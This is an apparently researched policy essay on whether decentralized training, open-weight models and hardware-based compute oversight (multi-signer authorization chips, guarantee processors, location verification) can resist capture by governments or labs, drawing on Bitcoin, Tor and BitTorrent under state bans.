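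American labs may already feel this pressure. When K3 launched, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quoted one observer who called them "clearly worried" and argued that their chief executives would otherwise have little reason to lobby against open weights. This is weak evidence, because the executives could also be lobbying because they think open models are dangerous.

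### Unreleased models and the cost of running open ones

Like decentralized compute, an exit option does little for people when someone else uses AI against them. Labs do not always release their most capable models, and Epoch AI warns that its index leaves out models without enough public test results. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, was one of two models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. An open model four months behind the public frontier could be much further behind a model that a lab uses only internally, and the danger of exclusive access depends on that larger gap.

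Large open models are also expensive to run. GLM-5, released in February 2026, needs about 1,490 gigabytes of memory at full precision, according to the programming education site freeCodeCamp. The recommended setup for a compressed version is eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost about $140,000 a year at $2 an hour each. Kimi K3 is larger and would need 20 H200s just to hold its parameters at one byte each.

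Most customers will therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. Several companies can host the same weights, so a customer can change hosts without changing models. But hosting depends on concentrated compute, and a government could cut off most users by ordering hosts to drop a model, even if the weights remained available. Smaller models that users can run themselves offer some protection. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

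Someone who can run far more copies of a model has more power than someone else with the same weights. More inference can also make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model succeeded in seven. If K3 has a 10% chance each time and the attempts are independent, 12 attempts give it a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition helps only with tasks the model can sometimes do, so it might not have helped K3 with the Chrome flaws.

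Open-weight models' lower prices partly offset the labs' advantage in chips. At the developers' listed prices, $1,000 would buy about 12 attempts at AISI's simulated attack with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 22 with GLM-5.2 and 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An organization with a modest budget can therefore run a lot of inference, but it cannot match a lab that owns or rents a large share of the world's chips.

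### Who decides what to release

Lambert observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that by February 2026 the open models attracting the most attention all came from China, whereas a year or more earlier they had almost always been Meta's. Developers decide whether to release the weights of each new model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety checks. It later held back GLM-5.4's weights.

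Alibaba may be moving away from open weights. Brukhman reported in July that the company had released three closed models in a row, which he interpreted as a shift toward making money. Epoch AI's data also list two of its recent models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through Alibaba's service. But that same month the investor Tunguz (2026) listed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among open models due soon, so the change may be partial. Either way, a developer that publishes its weights faces financial pressure, because it pays heavily to train a model and then has to compete with hosts that can copy it for almost nothing.

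The Chinese government could also restrict model releases, as it has restricted gallium exports. There is no good public evidence that it chooses which models companies publish. In 2025, CAISI found censorship in DeepSeek's models, which suggests that the state affects what Chinese models will discuss. Someone with the weights can retrain a model to reduce censorship, but would still depend on the government to allow future releases.

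American officials also have some control over the supply. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The November rule on remote access to chips doesn't mention open models, but it could have a similar effect by making it harder for Chinese developers to rent the compute they train on. If those developers stopped publishing, users could still turn to American open models such as Amazon's Ergo and Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that the startup Thinking Machines released in July. But Ergo's longer lag suggests that users would lose some capability.

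### An open project that depends on donors

Marin, the project training an open model on compute from the Huang family's foundation, publishes its code, its data recipe and saved copies of the model from different stages of training, along with the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. If Marin closed, another group would know how to continue its work but would still need the chips to do so.

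The project's history shows how much that matters. Its first model, trained on chips lent by Google, matched or beat a Meta model of the same size on 16 of 19 tests. For the next model, the team used spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that one full-time employee could not keep a large run going on such an unreliable supply. The team eventually moved to a stable set of machines.

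Marin now has ten full-time staff, employed by the nonprofit Open Athena, and rents Nvidia chips from CoreWeave. Its current model has 535 billion total parameters, and Open Athena expected the main phase of training to end on December 1, 2026. The run needs about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

There is no sign that either donor tried to influence the work. But Google competes with open models, and Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. The foundation's grant covers compute for about a year, after which Marin will need another grant or donor to train anything larger. Publishing recipes protects a project's knowledge, but a few people still decide whether the project gets the compute to use that knowledge.

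### Whether pooled training would secure the supply

Decentralists reply that companies, donors and governments can all stop supporting open models, so only pooled training can guarantee that new ones appear. Brukhman argues that a network could pay everyone who contributes and would not need a rich company willing to lose money. Epoch AI agrees that decentralized networks could lead to larger open models, provided the networks keep publishing their weights.

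That condition is the weak point in the argument, because a network that publishes its weights has the same financial problem as Alibaba. Long's design avoids this by withholding the full weights, but then users would have no copy and would depend on the network instead. Decentralists also go too far in saying that *only* pooled training would work, since governments, foundations or a consortium like Tapestry could pay for open models.

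A decentralized training run that used as much compute as an open-weight model like Kimi K2.5 would be one piece of evidence in favor of decentralized training. That target is much closer than the frontier. Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so a decentralized run would reach that level in the second half of 2027 if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, or in early 2027 if they grow 20-fold. The resulting model would also have to be nearly as good as the best open-weight models, which Covenant-72B was not.

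Covenant-72B's contributors earned rewards through a cryptocurrency network, which does not show that users would pay enough to support the next model. A network that published its weights and still covered its contributors' costs with money from users would be stronger evidence.

The need for pooled training would be clearest if companies stopped publishing open models. The best open model would then fall a month further behind every month, so a lag of 93 days would grow to about 15 months after a year. A pooled run would have to produce a better model than that one to give people anything new.

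## What Bitcoin mining, Tor and BitTorrent show about state pressure

Pooled training can guarantee a supply of new models only if it survives governments that want to stop it. No government is known to have tried to shut down a decentralized AI network, but governments have acted against older networks such as Bitcoin, Tor and BitTorrent, and all three still run. However, a network can survive and still be unusable in a country that banned it, or be too small to matter.

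### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared ledger and earns new coins. Hashrate is the number of guesses all miners together make per second, usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

China's share of global hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). Beijing then banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation (GulfBase, 2025). In June 2021 global hashrate fell by 38%, roughly China's whole share, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off at about the same time (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021).

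The network recovered in about six months. Hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, climbed almost to its earlier level, 194 EH/s, by December 21, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The June low exaggerates the damage, because analysts infer hashrate from how quickly miners find blocks, and on any one day that depends partly on luck.

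Much of the mining moved abroad. Between April and August 2021, the US share of mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. Many Chinese miners were used to moving, since they had taken their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan each rainy season for cheap hydropower. Kazakhstan proved an unreliable refuge. Within months, miners there faced power cuts, a week-long internet shutdown, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered operations.

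Other miners stayed in China and hid. Reported Chinese hashrate was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had never stopped and had at first disguised their location, because nobody could have built that many secret sites in a month. Sales figures also point to covert mining. Spirkovski reports in *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

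China still ranked third in mid-2026, with about 115 EH/s or 12.2% of the total, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by the mining services company Luxor. That is twice the entire network's low in June 2021, although newer machines are much faster. If Chinese machines are as efficient as the world average, they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's whole fleet did at the end of 2025. Chinese mining suggests that a load this large is easy to detect at large sites but not necessarily when it is scattered over many small ones, which qualifies the argument by supporters of compute oversight that large amounts of compute are easy to detect.

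Chinese miners lost their freedom, however. They depend on officials overlooking them, and they have little recourse in court if the police seize their machines. Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) describes rumors of police raids, and Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing covert mining.

Mining can also survive a ban because the government does it. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about 20% in a quarter. According to a local specialist quoted by Philpot, the state runs the overwhelming majority of the country's mining and cracks down on private miners who use the residential grid. State-run mining helps Bitcoin survive, but it doesn't limit the Venezuelan state's power.

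### Tor in China and Russia

Tor is a network of several thousand volunteer-run servers, called relays, that pass internet traffic along so that no single relay has access to both the sender's address and the destination. People use it to avoid surveillance and to reach websites their governments block.

Russian internet providers began blocking Tor on December 1, 2021. Russia then had more than 300,000 daily Tor users, or 15% of the world total, according to the Tor Project's *Tor in 2022, Russian Censorship, PrivChat #6* (2021). The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the regulator also blocked the project's website, saying it helped people reach illegal content.

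At first, only 15 of the more than 65 Russian networks that volunteers tested showed signs of blocking Tor, according to OONI's *Russia started blocking Tor* (2021). Even so, many users could no longer connect without help. The Tor Project's support staff resolved 1,784 requests in December 2021, compared with 1,456 in the previous eleven months combined, according to *Joydeep's Monthly Status Report for December 2021* (Joydeep, 2022).

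China has blocked Tor more thoroughly. *Detecting Censor Detection* (2017) tracked how long the entry points built into new versions of Tor's browser stayed reachable there. Censors blocked the first six batches between 2 and 35 days after release. From October 2016, they blocked new entry points before the public release. The study found no such blocking in Iran, so the outcome depended heavily on how much effort a government made.

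Neither country damaged Tor as a network. Losing every Russian user would have left 85% of users, and most of the relays they used were outside Russia. Nearly half of all relays were in Germany and the United States, according to *An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* (2024). Neither the German nor the US government has tried to shut Tor down, and the US government has been one of its largest funders. Tor has therefore survived hostile governments while the governments most able to damage it tolerated it.

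### Raids, lawsuits and blocking against BitTorrent

BitTorrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another instead of from a central server. As long as one complete copy remains online, others can get the whole file. Most government pressure has come through copyright law and targeted the websites where people look for files.

Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay, the best known BitTorrent index, in May 2006, and it was back within three days. A court sentenced four people behind it to prison in 2009. Another raid in December 2014 kept the site offline for nearly two months, but meanwhile people could use other indexes or copies of The Pirate Bay.

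The effects on use were larger than this record suggests, though often temporary. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) examines a Swedish law that made it easier to identify and sue people who shared files. Internet traffic fell by 16% relative to neighboring countries after the law took effect in April 2009, but the effect had almost disappeared after six months, probably because few people were sued. *Baywatch* (Poort et al., 2014) found that blocking The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands had no lasting effect on the share of people who downloaded from illegal sources.

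Blocking many piracy sites at once worked better than blocking one. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared three rounds of blocking in Britain. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other pirate sites. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7 to 12% more. The blocked sites still existed and determined users could still find files, but the extra trouble deterred enough people to lower the average amount of piracy.

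### Where each network is centralized

All three networks contain a few points where control is concentrated. In Bitcoin, most miners join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance bases its map of mining on location data from three or four pools that cover 32 to 38% of global hashrate. The companies running those pools know the approximate location of about a third of the world's mining, except where miners disguise it, and a government could demand that information from them.

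The supply of Bitcoin mining machines is even more concentrated. Bitmain has 82% of the market and the top three manufacturers have over 99%, according to CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin mining pushes sustainability agenda*. All three started in China. When Beijing banned mining, it let them continue selling machines abroad, so Bitcoin kept its supply of chips and recovered. Decentralized AI networks cannot count on a similar supply, because the US government already restricts who may buy the best AI chips.

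Tor depends on about nine directory authorities, servers whose trusted operators vote every hour on which relays belong to the network. If a majority of them went offline for long, Tor would stop working for most people until its developers replaced them. Hosting is another weak point, because two European companies, Hetzner and OVH, hosted relays with about 21% of the weight Tor uses to distribute traffic, according to figures in *Analyzing Trends in Tor* (2022). The same paper mentions someone who ran thousands of relays in an attempt to identify users, and a government that cannot shut down an open network could do the same.

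BitTorrent's control points are the indexes people use to find files. These have been easy to replace because they are small and anyone can copy them. Users once also needed central servers, called trackers, to find one another, but later versions of the software let them do this among themselves. The Pirate Bay closed its tracker in 2009.

### Covenant AI's exit from Bittensor

Bittensor's founder may have been a point of control over the network, which Covenant AI used to reward contributors to its model Covenant-72B. Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, weeks after describing the model. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

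Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and token. Three people, known as the triumvirate, jointly approve upgrades to the whole network. Dare accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling this group in practice. He said Steeves had cut off new tokens to Covenant's subnets, taken away its power to moderate its own community channels, retired its infrastructure, and timed token sales to put pressure on the company.

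The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reports that Steeves disputed each claim the next day. He said he could not suspend token payments on his own and that Dare had shut down his own channels. He admitted selling some of his Covenant tokens, but said he did so because the subnets were not running and that the sales came to less than 1% of his investment in the project. A member of the Bittensor community accused Dare of selling tokens worth 37,000 TAO (Bittensor's main currency), or about $10 million, as he left. Nobody has independently verified that accusation.

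The published accounts do not settle who was right about Steeves. Even in his version, three people had to approve changes to a network that was advertised as belonging to nobody, and a government could pressure those three people.

The quarrel also hurt contributors financially. TAO fell by about 25% that evening, and the token of the subnet that had trained Covenant-72B lost almost 63% in a day. Contributors who still held their pay in that token lost most of its value, even though no state had intervened. Anyone who had downloaded the model lost nothing, because Covenant AI had already released the weights under an open license. Dare said the company would continue decentralized training elsewhere.

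### How AI training differs

The table compares the older networks with decentralized training, using Covenant-72B as the example.

| | Bitcoin mining | Tor | BitTorrent | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per participant | One or more specialized machines | An ordinary server | A home computer | At least eight B200 chips |
| Power used by the network | About 22 gigawatts | Little | Little | About 0.24 megawatts |
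| Data exchanged | A few megabytes every ten minutes | Whatever users send | Each file, once per user | About 2 gigabytes sent per participant every 21 minutes, and more received |
| Coordination | Agreement on each new block | Hourly list of relays | Almost none | Every participant updates the same model each round |
| Ease of moving | Fairly easy | Easy | Very easy | Harder |

Bitcoin has an unusual advantage when it loses machines because its software adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle about every two weeks to keep blocks roughly ten minutes apart, however many miners there are. On November 14, 2026, for example, difficulty fell by 9.13%, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). After the adjustment, a network with half as many machines processes about as many transactions as before, so users hardly notice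 the loss, although the network is cheaper to attack.

Training has no such adjustment, because the amount of calculation determines how good the model is. If Covenant-72B had lost 38% of its compute, as Bitcoin did, its 91-day run would have taken about 147 days. A six-month recovery like Bitcoin's would be even worse, because at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, the compute behind frontier models more than doubles in that time. A training network that returned to its old size would then be twice as far behind.

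A small training network can lose some participants and keep training. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 24.4 participants submitted work in each round of Covenant-72B's training, but only 16.9 had their updates used. If half of the active participants had left and all the rest had submitted usable updates, training could have continued at about 72% of its usual speed. Participation fell at one point, and the team lengthened the training schedule to compensate.

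Covenant-72B would also have been easy to overlook. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, so the network's 17 servers would have used less power than many office buildings. Matching the compute behind Grok 4 in the same time would take a thousand times as much hardware, or about 17,000 servers drawing 240 megawatts. Chinese miners appear to hide about ten times that load, so power use alone might not reveal such a network. But officials could also look for purchases of servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars each, chip sales by the one dominant supplier, or the large data transfers that the servers must make on a regular schedule.

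Decentralized AI would also be harder to move than Bitcoin mining. Electricity makes up over 80% of miners' cash expenses, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, so a miner can do well almost anywhere with cheap power. Mining machines also work in basic buildings and tolerate interruptions, whereas AI servers generally need better cooling, networking and reliability, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). Only about 10% of the miners in a recent Cambridge survey had put any of their power into AI or similar computing. A participant trying to escape pressure from the US government might also need an export license from it to take advanced chips out of the country.

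### Training under a ban

Training is the AI activity least likely to remain useful under state pressure. A network like Covenant-72B's could probably survive one hostile country, because every participant had a full copy of the model and could resume training elsewhere. But it would be much less likely to keep growing fast enough to restrain the leading labs.

Bitcoin's recovery also depended on other countries welcoming the miners, above all the United States, which had 36.7% of global hashrate in mid-2026. None of the three networks has faced a joint ban by the major powers. China has shown little tolerance for networks it cannot control. If the United States alone banned decentralized training, a network could still run elsewhere, but it would lose access to most of the world's AI data centers, leaving it with fewer chips and more trouble replacing them.

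### Inference under a ban

Running a finished model is easier to protect, because each owner with enough chips can do it alone. If police close one site, customers can switch to the others.

People who rely on somebody else's machines would be in much the same position as Tor users, because the service could flourish abroad while their own government blocked most of them from reaching it. Running a small model on a personal computer avoids this problem, since there is no connection to block, but most individuals could run only models much weaker than Kimi K3. Inference would survive almost any ban in some form, but people in the banning country would probably lose access to the best models first.

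### Sharing weights under a ban

BitTorrent's history suggests that governments cannot remove a popular file, including a model's weights, from circulation. In March 2023, someone used BitTorrent to leak LLaMA, a model Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies, but the model remained available. File size is not much of an obstacle. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download in under three days.

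A ban could still change who uses the file. British internet users pirated less once piracy became inconvenient, and organizations have more to lose than individuals by breaking the law. A hospital or bank would be unlikely to run an illegal model even if its employees all knew where to download it, and no hosting company could openly offer one. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would have less reason to stop. A ban on widely shared weights would therefore tend to deprive law-abiding users of the model, including those who need it for defense, while many of the people it was meant to restrain kept using it.

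## How compute oversight could be built to resist misuse by its operators

Decentralized networks may survive a hostile government but do little to restrain it. Supporters of compute oversight want to restrain such a government directly, by making power over compute harder to abuse. Legislators can limit how officials use that power, and engineers can design chips so that no single official holds it.

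### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails for any government that regulates compute. The table matches them to the three forms of capture.

| Guardrail | Capture it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | By governments, against ordinary users; by incumbents, against small rivals | Consumer and AI hardware may become hard to tell apart |
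| Protect privacy | By governments and suppliers that could exploit customers' secrets | Officials may want more detail to judge a danger |
| Restrict in advance only where penalties afterward would be inadequate | By governments and incumbents that want permits for ordinary risks | Officials decide which risks qualify |
| Review controls at least once a year | By anyone who benefits from an outdated rule | Lobbyists get a new opportunity every year |
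| Add legal limits and procedures | Mainly by governments | Large companies can afford more lawyers |

Oversight that excluded small-scale computing would affect very few people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

To protect privacy, a regulator might learn only whether a training run complied with the rules. Cloud providers could identify their largest customers from billing data, such as hours of chip use, without reading anyone's code. Such limits matter most when a provider competes with its customer, as Google does with Anthropic, because a duty to report more would give the provider an excuse to collect a rival's secrets.

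The legal limits would specify which controls a regulator may impose and on whom, and what information it may demand. The procedures include public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, an internal inspector general, published reports and court review. They protect better against misuse by officials than against influence by incumbents, whose staff can comment on every draft. The five guardrails apply only to regulators, so none would stop a supplier from cutting off a customer on its own initiative.

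### One signature for every chip

Legal guardrails work only if officials obey them. In January 2025, Buterin proposed hardware that would make it technically difficult to single anyone out. The hardware relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

Every new industrial AI system would include a trusted chip that recognizes the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signed authorization from each of the three every week.

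The message would not name any device, so the same signatures would work on every device. The three bodies could not shut down a critic's data center without shutting down everyone's, and they could not easily exempt an army. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic was a private letter aimed at one company.

The signers might still secretly send their signatures to a favored user instead of publishing them. To prevent this, Buterin suggests the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger from which anyone could copy them.

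Buterin would leave consumer hardware out of the scheme. He expects the nuisance of connecting every week to discourage governments from extending it to laptops. He also calls the scheme temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The scheme also would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use.

Because the signers would have to treat everyone equally, they could not stop one reckless lab without also stopping hospitals and scientists that use the same kind of hardware. That would make them hesitate to use their power, which makes casual abuse less likely but could also delay them in a real emergency.

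### Guarantees built into hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more versatile device, in which a tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything that entered or left the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record the chip's work and sign statements about it. Many such devices could combine their records to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the exact amount used or anything else about the model.

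If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The device could only verify what a chip had done, or it could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a large training run without a safety test. The chip's owner or a group of governments might set the rules. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system of enforcement would have great potential for abuse. Their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. They say verification alone would give states no new power to coerce anyone.

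That last claim depends on who controls the device's software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require an update about every three months and block any chip that missed one. Whoever issued the updates could then withhold them to block chips, or add rules that turned the verification device into an enforcement device. Preventing this would require either letting the owner refuse updates or making the hardware physically unable to block the chip. But refusing updates would leave security flaws unrepaired.

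Some uses of the device would protect people who depend on a foreign supplier. A lab could put an encrypted model on chips that another country owns, so that the country could not copy or alter the model and the lab could not take it back. Unlike open weights, this would keep the model's safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among their possible rules. If chips could always run small jobs, for example, captured signers could not shut down everything even if they all agreed.

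The device could not detect a user's intentions. The calculations used to look for software flaws would look the same whether the user wanted to repair the flaws or exploit them. A country able to make its own chips could also leave the system by making them without the device.

### Which tools are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." The table gives some of these ratings and adds who would hold power under each mechanism.

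| Mechanism | Readiness | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers refusing customers | Currently deployable | One company |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | One government |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Inspectors, who cannot turn anything off remotely |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Whoever runs the checks |
| Guarantee processors that verify claims | Requires research and development | Whoever controls updates |
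| Off-switches inside chips | Requires research and development | Whoever issues permission to run |
| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | Several independent parties |

Apart from physical inspection, the tools that work today give power to a single organization, and the tool that most clearly divides power has no prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use for regulators, and that these chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A government that felt it had to act sooner would use the tools it already had.

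*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simpler mechanisms in the meantime, including offline licensing. In the version Ansari describes, a chip whose license expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. But if one government issued a separate license for each chip, it could quietly decline to renew a critic's. Buterin's single signature for all devices would prevent this abuse.

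### How many signers

Suppose a law requires signatures on any order to shut down a data center. Each signer has a 10% chance of being controlled by someone who wants an abusive shutdown, and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a justified one. The signers' failures are independent.

This example assumes that each signer independently has a 10% chance of being captured and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a justified order. With one signer, an abusive order passes 10% of the time. If two of three must sign, it passes 2.8% of the time, either because exactly two signers are captured (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or because all three are (0.1³ = 0.1%). If all three must sign, an abusive order passes only 0.1% of the time, but a justified order fails 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³) because one wrongful refusal is enough to block it. With two of three, a justified order fails just 0.7% of the time.

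Buterin's design reverses these roles, because the hardware needs all three signatures to keep running and any one signer can shut everything down by not signing. The chance that at least one of the three is captured is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A justified shutdown would almost never fail, since all three would have to wrongly sign.

| Rule | Abusive shutdown happens | Justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
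| One signer must approve a shutdown | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve a shutdown | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve a shutdown | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of three must sign to keep chips running | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must sign to keep chips running | 27% | 0.01% |

Buterin's requirement of all three signatures is therefore very good for stopping dangerous AI but poor for resisting blackmail. A shutdown would also hurt a captor whose own country relied on AI chips, which should deter many abuses. That risk would not deter a government that has few chips and is hostile to countries with many.

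Weekly signing also creates many opportunities for accidental shutdowns. If each body failed to sign one week in 1,000, a system that needed all three signatures would have a 14% chance of stopping needlessly at least once in a given year. For a system that needed two of three, the chance would be about 0.02%. A grace period would reduce this risk but also delay a justified shutdown.

### When signers fall together

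These calculations are too optimistic if one person or government can capture several signers at once. Suppose each signer still has a 10% chance of capture, but half of that risk comes from a common cause that captures all of them, such as a government that funds them. The chance that all three approve an abusive order rises from 0.1% to 5%. The chance that at least two approve it rises from 2.8% to 5.8%.

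Adding more signers would barely help, because the common cause would still produce an abusive order 5% of the time even if ten had to agree. Three agencies might offer little more protection than one if the same president can fire all their heads. Buterin's requirement of a body without military ties helps against a conspiracy of armed forces, but not against a government that controls both its army and its civilian officials. Signers should therefore differ in who appoints them, who pays them and which country's courts they answer to. They should also store their keys on different equipment, so that a single hacker could not steal them all.

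Nobody has settled how to choose the signers. Ansari also lists as open questions how to manage keys and what to do when a signer does not respond.

### Rules for using the power

When several people share a power, they still need rules for when to use it. A statute could set those rules, and Congress could add the following protections to the licensing bills it is already considering.

- Published criteria would state which dangers justify an order and what evidence officials need. A court could then compare the official's reasons with the purpose of the law.
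- Notice would give the company a chance to correct mistakes before losing access to compute. In an emergency, officials could act first and explain within a day or two.
- An appeal to a court would let someone outside the government overturn the order. The court would need technical advisers and a short deadline.
- An expiry date would make officials defend an order to keep it. Without one, the company has to persuade somebody to lift it, and officials can win by delaying.
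- Inspection and punishment would belong to different bodies. Inspectors would see confidential information but could not shut anything down, while enforcers could act only on the inspectors' findings.

The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a partial model for separating inspection from enforcement. It inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states but, as Ansari notes, cannot disable a reactor remotely. If an inspector and an enforcer each had an independent 10% chance of capture, an abusive order that needed approval from both would pass 1% of the time. Requiring both approvals would also block some justified orders. If each wrongly rejected 5% of them, independently, almost 10% would be blocked.

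Most of these protections guard against officials who misuse their power against a company. They do less to restrain a regulator that is too friendly to the labs, since a favored lab has no reason to appeal. Publishing inspection reports and letting competitors or members of the public challenge decisions would help more in that case.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Hardware controls can outlast the law that created them, even if that law divides power carefully. Chips stay in use for years, so a switch that one government builds for emergencies will pass to the next. This is the hardest objection for supporters of built-in controls to answer, and it applies to foreign governments as well as domestic ones.

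China's internet regulator raised this fear in the summer of 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology." China also had a commercial motive, since it wanted to promote its own chipmakers.

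Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied the accusation, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In his blog post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he also argues that such controls should never exist, because hackers could find and use them. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found exploitable flaws in it.

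Nvidia was addressing both the American and Chinese governments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, it published the post in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop their proposals for tracking or disabling chips. The company had sales to protect in China, but its point about security is sound. Sastry and colleagues, who favor compute oversight, likewise warn that attackers could take control of a remote shutdown mechanism.

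The Clipper Chip is less relevant to a design that anyone can examine. Petrie and colleagues would publish the guarantee processor's design and let experts from other countries take sample chips apart to check that they match it, which would reassure a suspicious buyer more than a blog post could. Suppose a manufacturer had secretly altered 1% of a shipment, and testers could always recognize an altered chip. Examining 300 randomly chosen chips would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The buyer would have to sample its own shipment, since the manufacturer might alter only the chips meant for one customer.

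### Location checks

The United States may soon require some form of location verification for advanced chips under the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking the chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders cleared the act in December 2026 to be added to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but had not yet voted on this one.

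*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for chips sent abroad. The department could choose inspections, for example, or signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to move chips back before a visit.

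A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

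The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

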